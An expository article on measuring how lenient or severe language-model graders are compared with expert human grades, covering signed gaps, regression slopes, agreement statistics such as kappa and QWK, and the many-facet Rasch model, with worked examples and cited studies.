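# Measuring the leniency of language-model graders against expert human grades

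## What it means for a language-model grader to be lenient

A language-model grader is a large language model prompted or trained to assess work such as essays, computer programs, research papers or other models' answers. It is lenient if its marks are higher, on average, than those qualified people give the same work, and severe if they are lower. Researchers have found both kinds. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared a language model with human raters and a conventional machine-learning scorer on two tasks. On both, the language model was the most lenient and the conventional scorer the strictest. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven were severe, averaging between 23 and 189 points below the human marks, and one was lenient, averaging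 30 points above them.

A grader's leniency depends on its prompt and scale as well as on the model. In the prompt template from Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the model is given a description of the task, the work itself, a rubric that defines each mark from 1 to 5, and sometimes a reference answer worth a 5. It writes feedback against the rubric and then gives a whole-number score. Other set-ups ask for a pass/fail verdict or for a preference between two works, though a preference has no level and so can't be too high. Only the rubric's wording and the reference answer, if there is one, connect the model's 4 to an expert's 4, and the connection is loose. When Li and colleagues listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed its score on about 24% of the responses in one benchmark.

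The harm a lenient grader does depends on how people use its marks. A school that relies on one passes students who should have failed. An author who uses one to check a draft paper may submit it too early. Benchmark builders who use one to score free-text answers publish accuracy figures that are too high, though they may still rank the models correctly. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compare this to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still gets the order right. In their tests, the small model Mistral 7B ranked nine models, including two versions of Mistral 7B, almost exactly as people did, although its individual verdicts matched human ones only moderately well.

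Leniency needs more care when developers use a grader's marks as the reward for training a model. If the grader adds the same bonus to every answer, the bonus largely cancels out in methods that compare each answer with others to the same question. But if the grader passes a wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake.

### A linear model of the gap

One line covers most of what can go wrong:

score = a + b × expert grade + error

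The expert grade is the mark that a qualified person, or a panel, gives the same work. Subtracting it from both sides leaves the signed gap:

signed gap = score − expert grade = a + (b − 1) × expert grade + error

A positive gap indicates leniency. Published figures need care because papers use different sign conventions. A larger "severity" value means a more lenient rater in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, but a stricter one in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which estimates the severity of people and models that rate summaries.

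Leniency means that the model's scores are higher than the expert grades on average, and such scores are called inflated. The line a + b × (expert grade) predicts the model's score for each work. Compression means that the slope b is below 1, so works that experts place two marks apart get predicted scores less than two marks apart. The error is the difference between a work's actual and predicted scores. It averages zero over the batch and has no trend with quality. Ordinary regression of the scores on the expert grades gives estimates of a and b for any set of works with both kinds of grade.

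It is tempting to read leniency straight off a, but that works only if b is exactly 1. Otherwise a is the score the line predicts for a work that experts would give zero, and there may be no such work in the batch. The average gap is

average gap = a + (b − 1) × average expert grade

so a grader with b below 1 looks more lenient on a weak batch than on a strong one, without any change in how it marks.

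### Four works and three graders

Suppose experts give four works 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the pass mark is 5. Three graders mark the same works. The signed gap is in brackets.

| | Experts | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work 1 | 2 | 3.5 (+1.5) | 6.25 (+4.25) | 4.25 (+2.25) |
| Work 2 | 4 | 5.5 (+1.5) | 6.75 (+2.75) | 4.75 (+0.75) |
| Work 3 | 6 | 7.5 (+1.5) | 7.25 (+1.25) | 5.25 (−0.75) |
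| Work 4 | 8 | 9.5 (+1.5) | 7.75 (−0.25) | 5.75 (−2.25) |
| Average gap | | +1.5 | +2 | 0 |
| a and b | | 1.5 and 1 | 5.75 and 0.25 | 3.75 and 0.25 |
| Works that pass | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

Grader A's only error is leniency. It grades every work 1.5 points higher than the experts do, which lifts Work 2 over the pass mark. Subtracting 1.5 from each of its grades would remove the error completely.

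Grader B compresses a range of six marks into one and a half, all above the pass mark, so every work passes. Its average gap of +2 comes mostly from the two weak works, and it is slightly harsh on the best work.

Grader C has the same slope as B but an average gap of zero, because its leniency to weak work cancels out its harshness to strong work. It gives the weakest work 2.25 marks too many and the strongest 2.25 too few. At a pass mark of 5, C passes the same two works as the experts, but it disagrees with them at pass marks of 7 and 4. At 7, it passes no works, although the experts pass Work 4. At 4, it passes every work, including Work 1, which the experts fail. The average gap also depends on which works are in the batch. On Works 1 and 2 alone, C's average gap is +1.5, the same as A's.

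For a compressed grader, the gap changes sign at an expert grade of a / (1 − b), which is 5 for C and about 7.7 for B. The grader is lenient below that grade and harsh above it. All three graders put the works in the right order and correlate perfectly with the experts, so a correlation would not show where they are lenient or harsh.

None of the three graders makes random errors. A grader that gave 3, 3, 5 and 9 would have a = 0 and b = 1, so it would show no leniency or compression, yet every mark would be wrong. Random errors are more likely to change the ranking when a grader's marks are close together. Neighbouring works are half a mark apart under grader C and two marks apart under grader A, so errors of half a mark in opposite directions can reverse two neighbours under C but not under A.

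Repeated runs average out the error that changes from run to run, but not a grader's stable disagreement about a particular work. In Sunkavalli's data, variation between runs made up 7.8% of the total variance in scores, and stable disagreements between particular graders over particular essays made up 14.3%.

### Slopes in practice

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a pattern close to Grader B's. Models rated pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. At least one rating in five differed from the score the same model gave most often to the same response, so the scores were quite noisy as well as close together. This is better evidence of compression than of leniency, because it compares scores for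 two responses rather than a model's score with an expert's on the same scale.

A grader that compresses scores can also be severe. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) estimated slopes from 0.29 to 0.44 for several graders of essays in ELLIPSE, a corpus of writing by learners of English. Google's Gemini, which had the highest slope, most often scored essays one or two levels below the human label when that label was between 3 and 5.

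A slope of 1 is the wrong benchmark for these graders because expert grades also contain error, and error in a regression's predictor flattens the slope. When the same paper regressed one human rater's level on the other's, the slope was only 0.50. The graders' slopes are below that too, and the paper argues that 0.50 is an easy benchmark, because a grader no noisier than one human rater would have a slope above 0.50 against the label.

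The models graded Sunkavalli's essays too severely on average, but they also showed Grader C's pattern, averaging 62 points too high on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 too low on the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of works picked for an extreme noisy score to land nearer the average when someone marks them again. In a cleaner check, using English essays with two independent human raters, the compression held up on two sets of essays, was absent on a third and reversed on a fourth, which is a good reason to measure the slope rather than assume it.

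A slope can exceed 1. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model and a person scored source code that software had reconstructed from compiled programs, before and after a language model cleaned it up. Both gave the cleaned-up version higher scores, but the model's scores rose 2.8 times as much as the person's. This is thin evidence because it comes from one human rater and 20 pairs, and the paper does not settle which of the two was wrong.

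The same linear model applies to pass/fail verdicts if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Then a is the share of bad work the grader passes, and a + b is the share of good work it passes. Thakur and colleagues, whose graders marked answers to trivia questions, used an equivalent pair of numbers. P_c is the probability that the grader judges correctly, and P₊, which they call leniency bias, is the probability that it marks an answer "correct" in the remaining cases. Therefore b = P_c and a = (1 − P_c) × P₊.

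For GPT-4 Turbo they estimated 0.87 and 0.69, which implies that it approved about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of right ones. The older Llama 2 70B had 0.66 and 0.99, which implies that it approved about a third of wrong answers. A leniency bias above one half does not guarantee a positive average gap. The break-even point a / (1 − b) here equals P₊, so on these figures GPT-4 Turbo would overstate the accuracy of a model that gets fewer than 69% of the questions right and understate the accuracy of a better one.

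### Where the terms come from

Psychologists described these faults in human raters about a century ago. Thorndike (1920) noticed that superiors who rated army officers on separate traits gave suspiciously similar ratings on all of them, and blamed a general impression of the officer, which he described as a halo. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace the term "lenient" to Kneeland in 1929 and "severe" to Ford in 1931. In 1922, Kingsbury called the habit of staying near the middle of the scale a fear of making distinctions. It later became known as central tendency.

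By 1980 researchers were using these terms in different ways. Some measured leniency against what the performance deserved, and others against the midpoint of the scale, which makes even an accurate rater look lenient if the subjects are good. When police sergeants rated their subordinates on two different forms, the choice of leniency index determined which form looked better. Saal and colleagues also proposed keeping "central tendency" for scores that cluster at the midpoint and using "restriction of range" for scores that cluster anywhere. Grader C shows both, while Grader B, whose scores cluster around 7, shows only restriction of range.

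*Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) arranged common rater faults on three scales: accuracy against randomness, harshness against leniency, and centrality against extremism. These scales correspond closely to the error, the average gap and the slope. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) introduced researchers to a statistical model that separates a rater's severity from the quality of the work. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, reports that the field generally regards severity as the most pervasive and harmful fault.

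Researchers have since applied the same tools to language models. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) looked for central tendency in models that score clinical tasks, where mistakes at the ends of the scale distort screening decisions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the many-facet Rasch model to human and model raters separately.

### Preferences for length and for a model's own output

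Verbosity bias and self-preference bias come up often in work on model graders and are easy to confuse with leniency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* defines verbosity bias as favouring longer outputs regardless of quality, and self-preference bias as giving higher scores to the model's own outputs. In both cases, the grader treats some kinds of work differently from others. Both would fit a category Eckes uses for human raters who become harsh or lenient depending on some identifiable feature of the situation.

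A grader that adds one mark to every long answer and takes one off every short answer is biased, but not lenient. On a batch that is half long and half short, its average gap from the expert grades is zero. On a batch of only long answers, the average gap is +1, and anyone who looked at that number alone would call the grader lenient. Grader A is the opposite case, because it adds 1.5 marks to every answer without favoring any kind.

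A researcher can test for a preference for length by varying the length of an answer, holding its quality fixed and seeing how the score changes. This doesn't require an expert grade, but measuring leniency does. To measure self-preference, the researcher takes the gap between the model's grades and expert grades on the model's own answers, then subtracts the same gap on other models' answers of similar quality. A benchmark in which a model grades only its own answers isn't enough, because a positive gap could come from self-preference, general leniency or both.

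## Comparing a grader's scores with expert grades

The direct way to measure leniency is to have experts grade some of the works that the model has scored and subtract their grades from the model's scores. The works should be a random sample of the ones the conclusion is about. Checking only the surprising scores biases the result. For example, if experts grade only the works that the model scored 9 or 10, regression to the mean will make even a grader with no leniency look lenient. A researcher who needs more weak works than a random sample would contain can oversample them, then weight each group by its true share when averaging.

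The experts should use the same rubric and scale as the model and grade without seeing its scores. People who see a score first tend to stay close to it, which would make the gap between the experts' scores and the model's look smaller than it is.

The average signed gap then comes with a 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the signed gaps and n is the number of works. If s is 1.5 marks and n is 100, the margin is 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.29. An average gap of +0.5 would then be clear evidence of leniency, while +0.2 would not. Halving the margin takes four times as many works.

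Small samples are common and sometimes support very few conclusions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several models with one legal expert on 30 documents. Some models reached what researchers conventionally call fair agreement, but the confidence intervals showed that the figures were unreliable.

The formula also treats the works as independent, which they often aren't. A grader that overrates one student's style will probably overrate all of that student's essays, so five of them carry less information than five essays by different students. Suppose the 100 works are five essays from each of 20 students, and the gaps on two essays by the same student correlate at 0.3. The variance of the average gap is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the essays were independent. The margin grows from 0.29 to 0.44, about the same as for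 45 independent essays. The same applies to answers from one AI system.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend estimating uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole items instead of single verdicts. Their advice is meant for rubrics, where the grader gives a separate verdict on each criterion and one misreading of an essay can make several verdicts wrong.

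### What each statistic detects

Most validation studies report a measure of agreement, either alongside the signed gap or instead of it. The table applies the usual measures to the three graders from the four-work example, in which the experts gave 2, 4, 6 and 8. Grader A adds 1.5 marks to every work. Grader B compresses the scores into the range from 6.25 to 7.75, and Grader C compresses them into the range from 4.25 to 5.75.

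| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed gap | +1.5 | +2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Percent agreement, pass mark 5 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
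| Cohen's kappa, pass mark 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

(The absolute-agreement figures assume a large batch with this pattern of marks, because the usual formula includes a correction for small samples.)

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, regardless of sign. Graders A and C both have an error of 1.5, although A scores every work above the expert grade and C scores half of them below it.

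Pearson correlation is the covariance of the scores and the grades, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations, and stretching or compressing the scores multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Pearson correlation therefore can't be used to detect leniency or compression. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how closely the grader's ordering of the works matches the experts'.

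An intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in marks comes from differences between the works. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between two raters, and the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. For one grader and one set of expert grades, they are

consistency = 2 × covariance / (variance of scores + variance of grades)

absolute agreement = 2 × covariance / (variance of scores + variance of grades + average gap²)

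Both versions of the intraclass correlation fall when the grader compresses its scores, because the covariance shrinks faster than the sum of the variances. Leniency lowers only the absolute-agreement version. If a paper reports "the intraclass correlation" without naming the version, Grader A's value could be either 1 or 0.82.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) starts from the average squared gap and compares it with what would happen if someone paired the scores and grades at random:

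QWK = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap under random pairing)

For Grader A, the average squared gap is 2.25 and random pairing would give 12.25, so QWK is 0.82. This matches the absolute-agreement figure because the two formulas are equivalent in a large batch, so reporting both adds no information.

QWK is popular for essay scoring and penalises both faults, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of leniency. It doesn't distinguish leniency from harshness, so a grader that took 1.5 marks off every work would also get 0.82. It also depends on how varied the works are. On Works 2 and 3 alone, Grader A's QWK falls from 0.82 to 0.47, although the grader still adds 1.5 marks. A low QWK on a batch of similar works may therefore be due as much to their similarity as to the grader.

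### Agreement on pass/fail verdicts

Percent agreement is the share of works on which the grader and the experts give the same mark or verdict. It's easy to inflate. If experts fail 90% of the works, a grader that fails everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the expert would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. A grader that fails everything gets a κ of 0, and so does one that passes everything, like Grader B.

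The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), percent agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 graders on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the reference labels 85% of the time and had a κ of 0.51, which implies chance agreement of about 69%. The paper attributes the difference to balanced labels, which can't be right, because two equally common labels would give chance agreement of only 50%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts ranging from 66% to 96% across 13 studies. Without the pass rates, readers can't tell how far each of those figures exceeds chance agreement.

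A grader can have a good κ at one pass mark and a poor κ at another. Grader C's κ is 1 at a pass mark of 5 but 0 at a pass mark of 7, where it passes nothing.

Thakur and colleagues showed in 2024 that a grader can agree closely with humans and still be lenient or severe. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which differs from κ only in calculating chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates. Three graders, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, had values in the high 80s on a scale where 100 is perfect, which is excellent by the usual standards. Yet graders with values above 80 gave models accuracy scores up to 5 percentage points away from the human ones.

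The gap in accuracy is the share of answers that the grader wrongly approves minus the share that it wrongly rejects. If the grader disagrees with people on 5% of answers, the gap can be anywhere from −5 to +5 points, depending on how the mistakes split between the two kinds. Thakur and colleagues report gaps of over 10 points for graders with more than 90% agreement. That is impossible if both figures come from the same answers, so the agreement figure is presumably an average over several of the tested models.

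Rao and Callison-Burch point out that accuracy, κ, the correlations and F1 all stay the same if the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong rejections are swapped. F1 is a common measure that combines precision (the share of the grader's passes that experts also pass) with recall (the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passes). In Rao and Callison-Burch's worked example, the grader and the experts both pass 40 of 100 works and both fail 30, while the grader wrongly passes 20 and wrongly fails 10. Accuracy is 0.70 and κ is 0.40. The grader is lenient because it passes 60 works and the experts pass 50. Swapping the 20 and the 10 leaves accuracy and κ unchanged, but the grader is now severe because it passes 50 works and the experts pass 60.

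Rao and Callison-Burch also show that five common statistics are identical on pass/fail data: Pearson, Spearman, one version of Kendall's rank correlation, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Reporting several of them therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one. κ differs from phi, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using the difference to measure how far the grader's pass rate has drifted from the human one. The difference seems too insensitive to be much use for detecting leniency. In their example, the grader passes ten more works than the experts do, but κ is 0.400 and phi is 0.408.

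Their better recommendation is to publish the four counts, or at least precision and recall, so that anyone can work out the direction of the error. They also recommend stating how the study combined several criteria. If a grader has a κ of 0.9 on a common criterion and 0.2 on a rare one, averaging the two gives 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85 and hides the poor agreement on the rare one. A study should also explain how it handled works that the grader said it couldn't assess, and the 24 papers in their survey rarely explained this. Counting those replies as fails lowers the grader's pass rate and can make it look severe.

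Some studies use a human benchmark instead of a fixed threshold. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a model's scores to correlate with the human consensus. It then calls the model human-like if the model's κ is within one standard deviation of the human annotators' average κ, which was 0.80. This test is stricter than correlation alone, but a model could still pass even if nearly all its errors were in the same direction.

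### Where the disagreements fall

An overall statistic also can't show which works or criteria cause the disagreement. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculated Pearson correlation, κ and the related Krippendorff's α for seven graders. The three statistics led to broadly similar conclusions and gave little insight into why models and people differed.

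*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examined where the disagreement occurs. Eight people and 17 open-weight models rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. For each group separately, the study estimated the quality of every summary and the severity of every rater, and used these to predict each rating. It defined a summary's residual hardness as the average distance between its actual and predicted ratings. High residual hardness means that the group rates the summary erratically, whether the summary is good or bad.

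The quality estimates from models and people had a correlation of 0.37, while their residual hardness on each summary and criterion had a correlation of 0.15. Some of that drop is probably noise, since an average of eight distances is imprecise. Models were most erratic on consistency, which is whether the summary is faithful to the article. About 75% of the summaries were hard for models on that criterion, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% for models and 57% for people. This difference between criteria is harder to attribute to noise, which is a reason to calculate the signed gap for each criterion as well as overall. Residual hardness ignores sign, so it can't show whether the models were too generous or too harsh on consistency.

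### Random error and severity in the expert grades

Experts make mistakes too, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Random error lowers the correlation between the model's scores and the expert grades by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = correlation with error-free grades × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in expert grades that comes from real differences between the works. If it is 0.64, a grader that would correlate at 0.90 with error-free grades correlates at only 0.72 with the experts' actual grades. Averaging the grades of two such experts raises the reliability to 0.78 and the correlation to about 0.80, without any change in the grader. Correlations from studies with different numbers of experts therefore aren't comparable unless they are corrected for reliability.

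The average gap is less sensitive to expert error. If an expert is as likely to give half a mark too many as half a mark too few, the errors cancel on average, so they widen the margin of error but don't push the estimate up or down. Errors don't cancel this way at the ends of the scale. For example, an expert can't overrate a work that deserves full marks, so any mistake makes the grade too low, and the model will look slightly lenient on the best works.

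If the only goal is a precise average gap, grading more works once is a better use of experts' time than grading fewer works twice. Random errors cancel in the average, and doubling the number of works reduces both the experts' and the grader's part of the error, while grading the same works twice reduces only the experts' part. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* discusses the same trade-off for benchmarks in general, where using more raters per item has the advantage of showing how much people disagree. A sensible compromise is to have most works graded by one expert and a subset by two or more.

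A harsh or generous panel is a more serious problem. If the experts mark half a point lower than most of their profession would, the gap will be half a point too high, however many works they grade. A researcher could not detect this error from the model's scores or the experts' grades.

### How the choice of people changes the gap

In *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people and Google's Gemini-3 rated 522 counselling dialogues produced by three AI counsellors: Qwen3-Max, TheraMind and PsychAgent, which the paper introduces. The people were graduate students with psychology-related training, so they were less qualified than practising counsellors. Each rater scored the counsellor from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

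| | Gemini minus Human 1 | Gemini minus Human 2 | Human 2 minus Human 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dialogues | −0.022 | −0.043 | +0.021 |
| PsychAgent | +0.009 | −0.066 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.096 | +0.014 | +0.082 |
| TheraMind | −0.170 | −0.076 | −0.094 |

The last column is the difference between the other two, because subtracting one gap from the other cancels out Gemini's scores. On PsychAgent's dialogues, Gemini is very slightly lenient compared with Human 1 and slightly severe compared with Human 2. The two people differ about as much as Gemini differs from either of them. Human 2 was more generous than Human 1 to PsychAgent and Qwen3-Max but harsher to TheraMind, so no single correction for severity would reconcile them.

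Gemini's gap against Human 1 is +0.096 on one counsellor and −0.170 on another, although the overall gap is only −0.022. This matters if the purpose is to compare the counsellors. Gemini put PsychAgent 0.73 points ahead of TheraMind, while Human 1 put it 0.55 ahead and Human 2 put it 0.72 ahead. Whether Gemini exaggerates the lead or gets it about right therefore depends on which student is the reference.

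Gemini agreed more with each person than they did with each other, with a QWK of 0.88 with Human 2 and 0.77 with Human 1, compared with 0.68 between the two people. Its QWK was higher with Human 2 even though its average gap from Human 2 was about twice its average gap from Human 1. The average gaps are all small on a five-point scale, and they are less certain than 2,088 ratings per rater would usually make them, because the dialogues came from only 25 cases. About 80% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which left little room for any rater to be lenient.

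Studies disagree on whether language models' scores correlate better with those of experts or non-experts. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 datasets of human judgments. On graded scales, every model's scores correlated better with non-experts' scores than with experts'. They speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* found the opposite. Its larger models' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from all eight human raters (five crowd workers and three experts) and 0.69 with those from the experts alone.

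The second result is better evidence about expertise because it holds the summaries fixed. Bavaresco and colleagues mostly compared expert-annotated datasets with different datasets annotated by non-experts, and these also differed in task and difficulty. But the higher correlation with the three experts may only mean that the crowd workers' ratings were noisier. Neither result shows whether experts are harsher than non-experts, since correlation doesn't measure how high or low the marks are overall. Researchers who replace experts with cheaper raters would have to measure the gap between the two groups' marks before they could call a model lenient by expert standards.

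Bavaresco and colleagues add that models and people may sometimes agree because they share a bias. For example, if both overrate confident prose by the same amount, the gap between their scores will be zero even though both scores are too high.

### Correcting human grades for severity

Differences in severity between experts distort estimates of leniency most when the experts grade different works. Suppose one expert marks a full point lower than another, and each grades the output of a different AI system. A model grader with no leniency would look a point more lenient on the system that the harsher expert graded.

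To correct for differences in harshness between experts, the researcher can have them grade some of the same works. If two experts grade the same 20 works and one averages 0.8 marks lower, the researcher can add 0.4 to all of that expert's grades and subtract 0.4 from all of the other's. Without shared works, the researcher can't tell a harsh expert from one who happened to receive weak work.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies a more sophisticated version with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each work and the severity of each rater together. In this model, the steps between scores, such as from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7, can differ in difficulty, and each rater can have different steps. The paper uses ratings from OpenAI's earlier research on summarisation, in which 15 trained raters scored news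 summaries from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

The raters agreed poorly, with a QWK between 0.31 and 0.50 on the four criteria, partly because the marks fell in a narrow range. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same mark 68.5% of the time, but the QWK was only 0.50 because most marks were at the top of the seven-point scale. Three raters were consistently more lenient than the rest, and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to stay near the middle of the scale. A model compared with that rater alone would probably have looked lenient.

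Correcting for rater severity changed the ranking of the sources considerably. In the raw averages, a model trained on human-written summaries came second among the language models, ahead of one trained on human feedback. Severity can't explain the whole change, because the second and third places had already swapped in a simpler statistical model that left out the raters and only allowed for unequal steps between marks.

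The correction measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters, so even with more data it can't detect that a whole panel is harsh or generous. The three severe raters were the ones who didn't give top marks to most summaries. They may have been too harsh, or they may have been the only raters using the full scale as intended. The model would raise their grades in either case. Deciding which explanation is right requires outside evidence, such as works whose correct grades a separate panel has agreed on in advance.

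### What a gap means when experts disagree

Expert grades can be unreliable, so a model whose scores differ from them isn't necessarily wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Kim and colleagues conclude that matching human verdicts is a fragile test of an AI reviewer. They asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews for correctness, importance and evidence. These assessments are a much better measure of whether a review is useful, but they don't replace the signed gap between model and expert scores, because a reviewer can make sound criticisms and still give too high a score.

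The NeurIPS result is a bigger problem for agreement statistics than for the average gap. Two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers have an average gap of zero, even if they choose very different papers. A model that accepted half of the papers would be more lenient than either committee.

Systematic differences between experts are harder to deal with. Suppose five experts grade the same large batch and their averages are 5.2, 5.6, 6.0, 6.3 and 6.9, which gives a panel average of 6.0. A model that averages 6.6 has a gap of +0.6, but it is less lenient than one of the five experts. If these experts are a random sample of their profession, the 95% interval for the model's gap from the profession's average runs from about −0.2 to +1.4. Narrowing that interval would require more experts, not more graded works. The +0.6 therefore describes how this model compares with this panel,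 but it is weak evidence that the model is more lenient than experts in general. A model that averaged 7.5 would be more lenient than all five experts, and its interval would exclude zero.

Experts sometimes disagree because the rubric allows more than one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies usually reduce several human ratings to a single correct label, even when a rater could reasonably defend more than one. For example, a rubric might give a 4 to "well supported" essays, and an essay might have a sound argument but no citations. Experts who think support means citations will give it a 3, and the others will give it a 4. If the majority choose 3, a model that gives a 4 will count as lenient, although it followed the rubric as faithfully as the minority did. The gap on such essays measures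 a difference in interpretation, so subtracting it from the model's scores would impose the majority's reading without telling anyone. It would be better to rewrite the rubric and have the experts and the model regrade the essays.

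## Estimating severity on essays and exam answers

The many-facet Rasch model estimates every rater's severity on a common scale, even if the raters marked different essays. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used it to correct human grades, and it works the same way when some raters are language models.

### How the many-facet Rasch model works

The model predicts how a rater chooses between two adjacent marks, such as a 2 and a 3:

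log(probability of the higher mark / probability of the lower mark) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − threshold

Quality is a property of the essay, and severity is a property of the rater. Criterion difficulty accounts for raters marking everyone lower on, say, grammar than on organisation. The threshold is the difficulty of moving from one score to the next, which can differ between steps because raters may give a 3 readily but hesitate to give full marks. All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Severity has the opposite sign to the signed gap, so a lenient rater has a negative severity and a positive gap.

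If the right-hand side adds up to x, the rater gives the higher of the two marks with probability

e^x / (1 + e^x)

Suppose an essay has a quality of 1, and the criterion difficulty and threshold are both 0.

| Severity | x | Probability of the higher mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 1 | 0.73 |
| −0.38 (lenient) | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| +2.34 (severe) | −1.34 | 0.21 |

The last two severities are the extremes that Sunkavalli found among twelve language models marking Brazilian essays.

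The model predicts a mark on a whole scale by combining these steps. On a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, the neutral rater's odds are e² (7.39) for a 1 over a 0, e¹ (2.72) for a 2 over a 1, and e⁰ (1) for a 3 over a 2. Multiplying these odds in sequence gives the four marks relative weights of 1, 7.39, 20.09 and 20.09, and an average mark of 2.22. The same calculation for the severe rater gives 0.59.

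The number of marks that a severe rater takes off depends on the essay:

| Quality of the essay | Neutral rater | Severe rater (+2.34) | Marks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.55 | 0.40 |

The weakest essay has few marks to lose, and the strongest is so good that even a severe rater usually gives it a 3. In raw marks, this rater seems to compress the difference between the first two essays from 1.44 to 0.50, although its severity in logits is constant. Severity near the bottom of the scale can therefore produce a slope below 1 in raw marks, so it's useful to report severity in both raw marks and logits.

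Software estimates the terms by searching for the values that make the observed marks most probable. The marks alone don't determine the zero point, because adding the same amount to every quality and every severity leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers often set the average rater's severity to zero, but to measure leniency against experts they have to treat the expert grades as another rater's and set that rater's severity to zero. The choice makes a big difference in Sunkavalli's data, where one of the twelve models marked higher than people did but six marked higher than the average of the twelve.

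If every rater marks every essay, plain averages show who is severe. Sunkavalli's graders ranked in the same order of severity whether he used averages or either of two programs for fitting the model. The model is more useful when raters mark sets of essays that only partly overlap.

The standard many-facet Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, that a rater is equally severe to everyone, and that the order of marking has no effect. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) argue in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that these assumptions often fail. Their extension multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by a number that can differ between raters. A rater with a low number responds weakly to quality, much like a compressed grader. The extension also lets a rater's mark depend on the quality of the previous work, which matters if a language model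 marks a stack of essays in one conversation.

The infit statistic compares the squared differences between a rater's actual and predicted marks with the size the standard model expects. A value near 1 is ideal, and a low value means that the marks are more predictable than the model expects. Sunkavalli's values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, which he attributes to each language model giving five closely related marks in a single reply. He therefore treats the logits as a summary and bases his conclusions on raw points.

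### The audit of August 2026

Sunkavalli's study is the most thorough test of severity in model graders so far. He pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the main data. The study used 2,377 essays from two public collections. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria in steps of 40. The 1,400 English essays came from four sets in ASAP, a 2012 essay-scoring competition. Two trained people had independently marked each English essay.

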